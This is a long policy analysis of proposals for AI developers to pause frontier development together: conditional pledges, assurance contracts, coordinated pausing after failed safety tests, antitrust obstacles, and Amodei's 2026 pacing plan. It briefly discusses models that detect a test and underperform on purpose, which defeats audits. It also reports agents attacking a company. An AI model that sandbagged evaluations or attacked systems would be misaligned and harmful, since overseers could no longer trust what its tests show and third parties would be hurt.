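Each gap gives a developer a way to continue without breaking its promise. If "every other lab in the world" must stop, a single obscure start-up can prevent the promise from ever taking effect. "Bigger models" might not cover further reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. Without an agreed auditor, a company can always doubt that its rivals have stopped.

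The missing date matters most, because without a set time to stop together, each company could wait forever for the others to stop first. A usable promise might read: "If these four named companies sign by 1 February, we will start no training run above a stated size from 1 March to 1 September, provided that the auditor has access to all five of us." Everyone would then know if a company broke its promise.

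Even a well-drafted promise may be hard to act on. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to obtain than a unilateral one. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. Irving proposes that it stop capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no other company pauses.

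He was replying to Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes campaigns urging safety-minded companies to stop whether or not others do. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause probably will not happen, and that such campaigns make a good outcome less likely without one. Irving's plan avoids part of this objection because it lets the company start again.

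Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes the same order for countries. The United States would pause AI research and development first, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. By contrast, Hassabis and Amodei wanted the other side dealt with before slowing down themselves.

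### How an assurance contract works

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed it. Crowdfunding sites use the same design when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose five developers, A to E, are considering a six-month pause under a contract that takes effect only if all five sign. A can sign without fear of pausing while a competitor continues, provided everyone keeps to the contract. A also cannot gain by staying out and letting the others pause, because there is no pause without its signature. But any one of the five can block the pause by refusing to sign. E might refuse because it thinks the danger is imaginary, or because it wants something in return for its signature.

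If the pause takes effect once three developers sign, E can no longer block it. When A, B and C sign, they stop, while D and E continue with fewer competitors. Each developer therefore has a reason to stay out and hope that three others sign.

To see how the number of signatures matters, assume that each developer has an 80% chance of signing, whatever the others do.

| Signatures needed | Nobody pauses | Some pause, others continue | All five pause |
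|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| 3 | 6% | 61% | 33% |

Lowering the number from five to three nearly eliminates the risk that no pause happens, but the added pauses are all partial. The chance that all five pause stays the same.

Letting a pause contract take effect with fewer signatories would probably lower the chance that every developer pauses, because the terms affect who is willing to sign. Suppose five developers decide independently. Each has a 90% chance of signing a strict contract that requires all five, because it guarantees a complete pause, and a 60% chance of signing a loose one that requires only three, because signatories could fall behind developers who don't sign. All five then pause 59% of the time under the strict contract and only 8% under the loose one. The loose contract also produces a partial pause 60% of the time, so it is still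 more likely to start some kind of pause (68% against 59%).

The harm from a partial pause depends on who stays out. If D and E are a year behind, the other three lose little by pausing for six months. If D is an American rival only a few weeks behind, it will overtake them long before the pause ends. A contract could deal with this by naming the developers who must sign and counting signatures only among the rest. It could also take effect with three signatures but expire after a month unless the other two had joined. Irving's plan is similar to a contract that takes effect with one signature and lets that developer leave if nobody else signs.

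### A pledge by researchers instead of companies

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies the same design to employees. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab signed the same statement. The proposal leaves both numbers open but suggests counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and China's Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

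A survey would first establish whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge. If enough would, a secure website would collect their real names, check where they worked, and publish the names only if the pledge took effect. Until then, it would show how many had signed at each lab, without identifying the labs. The plan followed the example of a moratorium on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), in which synthetic biologists who could not rule out a catastrophe gave up a line of research they had pioneered.

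This pledge is stricter than a contract between five companies, since too few signatures at any one of seven labs would block it. The proposal illustrates the public count with 27 signatures at one lab, 98 at a second and 125 at a third. If these were the only labs and each needed 100 signatures, nothing would happen, despite the 250 signatures in total. If each needed 25, the pledge would take effect, but the first lab might lose only 27 people and barely slow down. Requiring the same number at every lab also ignores their sizes, because 100 researchers could be half the staff of one lab and a twentieth of another's. A percentage of each lab's researchers would be fairer, though harder to check from outside.

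The practical obstacles are serious. The website would have to verify people's employment at a lab without alerting the lab, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. People who walked out could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Those on H-1B work visas in the United States would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

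The pledge also has no closing date. Someone who signed in May might have to stop work two years later, when they have a different job or a family to support. The proposal would let people withdraw, but then the number of signatories could look sufficient and shrink just as the pledge was about to take effect. A closing date would reduce both problems.

One reader replied that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, so a walkout might not slow it much. He wanted the pledge to commit people to safety work, particularly on keeping models' reasoning readable. He also estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. Meta and xAI were already on the list. The proposal's author answered that labs were still generally thought to need their researchers, but agreed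 that a walkout might soon no longer be able to make a major difference.

According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act and that the industry could not regulate itself. But employers could just as easily cite a low number of signatures as proof that their staff were not worried. The survey would help distinguish these explanations if it asked people why they would not sign.

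### Is the promise free?

The journalist Robert Wright, in a newsletter quoted by New Savanna, welcomed Hassabis's answer but called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". His answer is also a poor guide to intentions, because even a developer that planned to keep going would benefit if its competitors stopped, and so would have a reason to say it would join them.

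The reply is that developers race partly because each assumes that the others will never agree. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at the March protest, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament. His testimony, published on openparliament.ca, described chief executives as desperate for something to defuse the race but generally convinced that nothing could. If he is right, each public promise gives other executives some reason to reconsider. Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that debates about pausing rarely get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral, and public promises to stop if others do would help with that too.

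Trazzi argued in exchange4media's *'Stop the AI Race'* that once everyone has agreed to a conditional pause, "we can enforce this". But Amodei objected in January that nobody could enforce an agreement with China, and promises from Altman and Musk would not change that. Those promises would at least show that the American companies were not the obstacle, and a government could use them in negotiations with China.

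By March 2026, Hassabis was the only chief executive who had come close to making this promise, which suggests that it has drawbacks. Some may worry about how investors would react, or that the condition might one day be met. Others, like Amodei in November, may have reasons to continue that have nothing to do with competitors. Asking for the promise is therefore most useful when a developer refuses, because a developer that would not stop even if everyone else did can no longer cite competition as its reason for continuing. A developer that agrees can show that it is serious by naming its terms and letting auditors in before anyone else has signed, since it would immediately have to spend money and give up some secrecy.

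## A scheme for pausing together, and whether antitrust law allows it

A promise to stop if everyone else stops doesn't specify what danger would justify stopping or who would decide that it had passed. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed answers more than two years before the executives spoke at Davos. Under its scheme, if one developer's model fails a safety test, the other developers stop similar work too. An assurance contract could set when such a scheme takes effect. It is less clear whether developers could legally sign one, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to do together.

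### From a failed test to a restart

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, designing biological weapons or manipulating people.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and delays any further runs. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no research that would help others build one.
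3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same work on their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, protects it better against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. The others add safeguards where they need them.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold.

Unlike the 2023 open letter, this scheme requires a pause only after a model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett want failures to be rare because pausing is disruptive, but a test that is too easy to pass would miss dangerous models. They do not say how hard the test should be. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people could disagree widely about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

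The pause also requires developers to restrict access to similar models they have already released, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private. Z.ai and Moonshot could not join without changing how they release their best models.

A developer can report a failure to the others directly, publish the news, or tell a third party that passes it on. Publishing also reaches developers outside the scheme, but it lets attackers know what models can now do. A third party can limit the message to what the others need to know.

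Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold for restarting higher than the danger threshold for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could make small changes until its model barely passed. Developers could each decide when to restart, vote on it, or leave the decision to a third party. If each decides alone, those whose models did not fail will probably want to restart first.

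### Four ways to run the scheme

The scheme could run on public pressure, a contract between developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, or law.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the others | Who ends the pause | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing results | Each developer | Could start at once | Nobody can enforce it |
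| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The developers together | Binding, with penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everyone | The auditor | The auditor | Same tests and thresholds for all | Gives one organisation great power |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Strongest enforcement | Slow to pass and open to lobbying |

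Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version of the scheme to voluntary pausing, which relies on developers publishing test results so that outsiders can press them to stop. A developer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. A pausing agreement would add contractual penalties and an independent arbitrator. Developers could also make the promise to pause a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

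They consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it seems useful and achievable. The auditor would have access to the models, so it could also check to some extent whether developers had stopped. In the long run they want a legal duty, partly because they think elected governments should be involved in decisions about serious threats to the public.

In every version, the developer whose model fails stops first, so developers don't get stuck waiting for one another to pause. But Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept an auditor only if their main competitors do too, so developers could still get stuck waiting for one another to sign up.

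### An imagined failure in 2027

Suppose developers A, B and C have all hired the same auditor, and developer D has not. A model fails if it breaks into more than one of 20 well-defended test networks without human help. Under the contracts, another model counts as similar if it has used at least a third as much computing power as the failed model. To restart, a developer must show that its model cannot break into any of 40 networks.

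| Date | What happens | What stops or restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A's half-trained model breaks into six of the 20 networks | A stops the run, cancels fine-tuning planned for April and moves the model to isolated computers |
| 2 March | The auditor tells B and C which test the model failed and how much computing power it had used, but not how A trained it | B stops training a similar model and restricts a related one already on sale. C's model has used only a tenth as much computing power, so C continues |
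| 23 March | B's model breaks into none of the 40 networks | The auditor allows B to restart |
| 29 March | A traces the ability to one set of practice tasks | The auditor allows A to retrain an earlier copy without them, and nothing else |
| 19 April | A's retrained model breaks into none of the 40 networks | A resumes normal training |

A loses seven weeks, B loses three and C loses nothing. B has a reason to share safety methods with A, because B loses time when A's model fails. Alaga and Schuett hope the scheme would encourage such help. But A loses the most, so it has a strong reason to keep its model from failing, or from appearing to fail.

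### How the scheme could go wrong

A could not withhold the result, because the auditor ran the test. But A could submit a weaker copy of the model, or train the model to do badly on tests of hacking. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released, though this does not show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. An auditor could detect a swap by comparing the two versions' answers to secret questions, or by asking the company supplying the computers to check a digital fingerprint of the weights. Neither check would catch a model that detects a test and underperforms on it.

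B might object that its model works differently from A's and should not count as similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing design, size, training data and computing power, but leave the definition to later research. Any simple rule will get some cases wrong. C's smaller model might be just as good at hacking if C has better methods, and B's might turn out to be harmless. One solution would be to test every participant's latest model immediately after a failure and use similarity only to decide who has to pause until the results are in. If the tests took three days, B would pause for three days instead of three weeks.

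Needless pauses become more common when developers pause together. Suppose each test has a 2% chance of failing a safe model, and three developers each submit four models a year. A developer that stops only for its own failures has about an 8% chance of at least one needless pause in a year. If it also stops for the others' failures, the chance rises to 22%, because all 12 tests count. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test before anyone stops would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring a model to fail both would catch only 81%.

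Some false alarms might be deliberate. A leading developer could trigger a pause to hold up its competitors, and a trailing one could do so to catch up, particularly if it had chosen its own auditor. Open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would make it riskier for a developer to fake a failure. In the example, A loses more time than B, so it would gain little from faking a failure unless it already had a product on sale that B was about to overtake.

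D can carry on throughout. If it is a leading American developer, it could well pass A within those seven weeks. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that people exaggerated the danger of Chinese companies catching up. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit China's supply of chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The last reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies follow the leaders closely. A seven-week pause would still be too short for most Chinese developers to catch up, but several pauses in a year might give them enough time.

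Developers may also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, and capabilities could then jump when large training runs resume. Even safety research can increase capabilities, because training a model on human feedback makes it more useful as well as better behaved. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power for safety work during a pause, but this would also slow research that the pause is meant to allow.

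### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Antitrust law protects customers from agreements between competitors not to compete. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, they can charge more for each loaf, and some people go without. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, because such agreements are nearly always harmful.

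Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to restrict output, since competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products. A pause works better with firm commitments, a duty to notify, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

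Good intentions might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by states and customers that the federal government cannot stop.

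Courts sometimes allow competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a Supreme Court case about college football. The Court judged that case by the rule of reason because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on rules. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product depends on an agreement, because they already sell models without one.

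### Ranking the versions by legal risk

Felstead's two papers apply this reasoning to Alaga and Schuett's versions of the scheme. The table lists the versions from safest to riskiest under US law.

| Version | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None | Companies that obey a law are not conspiring |
| Voluntary pausing | Low | Each developer decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Considerable, but easier to defend | An independent auditor applies objective tests, yet one developer's failure still stops another's work |
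| Pausing agreement | High | Competitors promise each other to restrict output |

Alaga and Schuett thought that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they noted that they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less optimistic. In the 2027 example, A could lawfully have decided to stop on its own. The difficulty is that B stops because it has promised to hold back its own model when a competitor's fails, and that promise makes the pause a joint one.

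The same distinction affects the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to assist a safety-conscious competitor. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could assist the competitor only if the competitor agreed, and Felstead thinks that agreement might break the law.

Unconditional commitments have a legal advantage that debates about AI races tend to overlook, because they require nothing from competitors. A developer that publicly offers to pause if the others do invites a reply, and a plaintiff could present the offer and the reply as an agreement.

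### Acting independently

Subscribers to the leading chatbots sued on roughly those grounds on 18 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the companies reached an agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly responded in agreement. The subscribers say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. A fuller version of the article by Huamani (2026) adds that they do not object to each company slowing down by itself. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). That decision does not settle whether there was an agreement.

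To reduce the antitrust risk, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments separately, without discussing them with each other, and report dangerous abilities without mentioning plans to pause. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly notes that a joint promise to slow down looks very different to a court from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

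Separate decisions can still lead to a long court case if they look coordinated. In November 2026 a judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of agreeing to limit the supply of memory chips. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* reports that the companies said they were competitors who watched each other closely but made their own choices. The judge thought the allegations described something "more akin to hawks flying in formation", though she did not find that the companies had broken the law. AI developers that paused within days of each other could face the same accusation of coordinating. Their best protection would be a record of each company's own reasons for pausing, such as its test results.

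### Standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers partial protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that develop technical standards, and those that notify the government can limit damages to actual loss. Developers could probably use the act to design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements by joint ventures to restrict the marketing or supply of products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a defined danger, last a limited time and allow outside review.

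A professional association might have more freedom. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a body comparable to the American Medical Association could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The paper claims only that there is an arguable case for judging such a ban by the rule of reason. One condition is that the ban must not directly affect output, which would be hard to show if it required all members to stop training on the same day.

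### Guidance and exemptions

Developers could use official guidance to learn which agreements the government would challenge. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. Even the old guidelines would have given little protection to a joint pause. Under them, the agencies presumed cooperation lawful if the companies had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. A pause by all the leading developers would meet neither condition.

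In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division was considering an update to a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet with any leading developer, and that none had asked for a meeting. An update would help with the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement deals with technical threats and does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

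Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This seems the most practical route, since it requires no new law and would force the developers to write down their terms. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, states or a later administration.

Only Congress could remove most of the remaining legal risk, by requiring pauses or exempting them from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption for companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. Felstead supports the draft as a way to protect information sharing. The exemption would cover the auditor's message to B more clearly than B's decision to stop training.

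Amodei asked in his September essay for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this "moat-digging" and suspected the companies of wanting protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, also objected. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes him as saying that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

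Altman wrote in reply to Amodei that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work to give people confidence in AI safety. He is right about much of that work, because each company can let outside evaluators into its own offices without asking a competitor. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has also said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption. But neither Altman's statement nor Kanter's establishes that competitors may agree to stop training.

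No US authority appears to have approved a joint pause or exempted one from antitrust law. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether developers needed an exemption or guidance to slow down together. Most of the experts rejected an exemption but saw some value in guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that the 1978 engineers' case lets officials weigh safety against lost competition, so even favourable guidance might not survive in court.

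### The position in the European Union

A US exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies can no longer ask for permission in advance, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

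The developers did not seem to be seeking help there either. In September a European Commission spokesman said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

Article 101 does allow a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, and the Commission or a court may later disagree. The last condition would be particularly hard to meet if every leading developer paused. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing. On that view,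 an agreement on how to test models for hacking ability would be much safer legally than one on when everyone may resume training.

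## The 2026 plans to slow all leading developers

The antitrust waiver Amodei requested was one part of a plan to slow all the leading developers together. In June 2026, Anthropic had called for the option of a joint slowdown, and by mid-September Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's plan. They agreed on slowing down, but not on how much to slow, what would trigger the slowdown, or how to check on one another.

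### From June to September

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the length of task that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development, so that safety research and public institutions could keep up.

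If developers had a way to check on each other, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" when others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company had withdrawn its general promise to pause little more than three months earlier. The new statement was firmer than the remarks at Davos because it was in writing and named a condition. But it expressed only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and nobody could yet meet the condition because the means of checking did not exist.

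The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in late July and eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. Its request covered only "automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

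By 12 September, when he published his essay, Amodei thought the need was urgent. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

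The replies to Amodei's proposal came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and in the evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public is a much smaller concession than Amodei wanted, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

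### What each of Amodei's steps depends on

| Step | What would happen | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get lasting, employee-like access to each developer | Nobody |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress | The other developers, and governments where the law stands in the way |
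| Global coordination | The United States and its allies seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states | China |

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. OpenAI soon promised to follow. Anthropic's commitment is unconditional, but it doesn't slow AI development. Evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei puts them first because he thinks nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

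Only the second and third steps would slow development, and both depend on others. Amodei gave no figure for the permitted rate of progress. The word "unchecked" also leaves room for disagreement, since a developer might argue that the limit does not apply to progress its evaluators have approved. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so companies could start on common standards before every lab had evaluators.

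### How much slowing the American lead allows

According to Amodei, developers in democracies can slow down in the second step only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because slowing more would let Chinese projects that had not slowed overtake them.

Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months. If the Americans drop to half speed while the Chinese continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 28 months, but the gain is still seven months, because slowing more gently only spreads the same delay over a longer period.

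Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", but a seven-month lead doesn't allow that much time, so he also wanted to widen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals: tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and the use of overseas data centres, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He thought a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate. That timetable fits poorly with his fear of an internet-wide attack within a year.

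Some critics think any slowing is too dangerous. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the underlying assumption that Chinese developers would keep their present speed. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by one estimate should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation lets the Chinese labs close about half of that gap. If American labs held back each new model for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

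This matters a great deal for the cap. If the lead is *L* months, and American and Chinese developers work at fractions *r* and *v* of normal speed, the time gained before the lead disappears is

*L*(1 − *r*)/(*v* − *r*),

provided that *v* is larger than *r*. With a seven-month lead and American developers at half speed, a drop in Chinese speed to 70% would raise the gain from seven months to 17.5, which is within the range Amodei wants. The 70% is only an illustration. If Chinese developers slowed as much as the Americans, there would be no cap.

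ChinaTalk's argument is strongest for delays in release, which give Chinese developers less to copy but do not slow the growth of capabilities inside American labs. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow that growth, but would also reduce the American lead over China. Delaying releases is therefore the safest of these measures with respect to China, but it does the least about the danger Amodei describes.

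Aditya Sinha raises a different objection to the plan in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express. He uses a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear being exploited (as in the assurance game), or the leader may pause while the follower races. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the value of winning, the harm from losing control, and doubts about whether there is a prize.

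Sinha thinks that Amodei plans for the sprinting follower, and that in the model the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet he counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. Chip controls could still gain time by slowing the follower, but they would give it no new reason to stop.

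### Levels of international agreement

The Los Angeles Times reported that Amodei described four possible agreements with China, from the most feasible to the hardest. The last column of the table lists what an inspector would have to find out.

| Agreement | Example | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | No AI help with biological weapons | Whether models refuse such requests, which anyone with access can test |
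| Testing before release | Tests for hacking and biological risks, perhaps under a global standards body | Whether each model passed its tests before it went on sale |
| "Speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | AI may improve AI, but more slowly | How quickly this is happening inside a company |
| Full pacing, or a pause | A large cut in the overall rate of progress | Whether training has slowed everywhere, including at secret sites |

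Amodei argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, since progress would still be "somewhat fast". He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

Sinha replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. That example suggests governments should begin with limits they can observe. A waiting period is easier to check than a rate, because an inspector needs only two dates. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei's November essay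 proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve the next.

### What a developer has to know before it stops

A developer whose pause depends on others pausing needs to know that the others have stopped their declared training runs, have no undeclared ones, and are not using their staff and chips for the same work under another name. Favaro and Clark thought that even detecting a hidden run would be much harder than detecting a weapons programme. Training is easier to conceal than a missile silo, the chips have many legitimate uses, and a developer that cheats could take the lead. They added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. In his September plan, Amodei suggests who could collect the evidence but doesn't say who would rule on it.

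| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company has stopped its known runs and is following its own rules | What happens at companies that do not admit them, or in projects that staff conceal |
| Monitoring of computing power | Where large numbers of chips are, and roughly how heavily they are being used | From outside, whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
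| Incident hotline | What one government chooses to tell another about an accident | Whether anybody has slowed down |

Monitoring could be imperfect and still catch large training runs. If a run needs all of a developer's chips for three months, a developer that secretly used 5% of them during a six-month pause would complete only a tenth of it. To finish the run during the pause, it would have to divert half its chips, which an inspector with access to the data centres would almost certainly notice. Small experiments are harder to police. A few chips may be enough to find a better training method, and a developer that found one during the pause could jump ahead when it ended.

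Much of this technology does not exist yet. The think tank IFP has proposed that CAISI and the industry form a consortium to build prototypes and test them on real hardware. It also wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Military work would be another obstacle. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks. Foreign inspectors would be very unlikely to get access to those networks, and China would presumably keep foreign inspectors out of its own.

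### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began the first step within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

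METR was the only organisation in Anthropic's top tier of evaluators in October, though Anthropic was also working with Accenture and talking to Hugging Face. Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needed the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and will not need approval.

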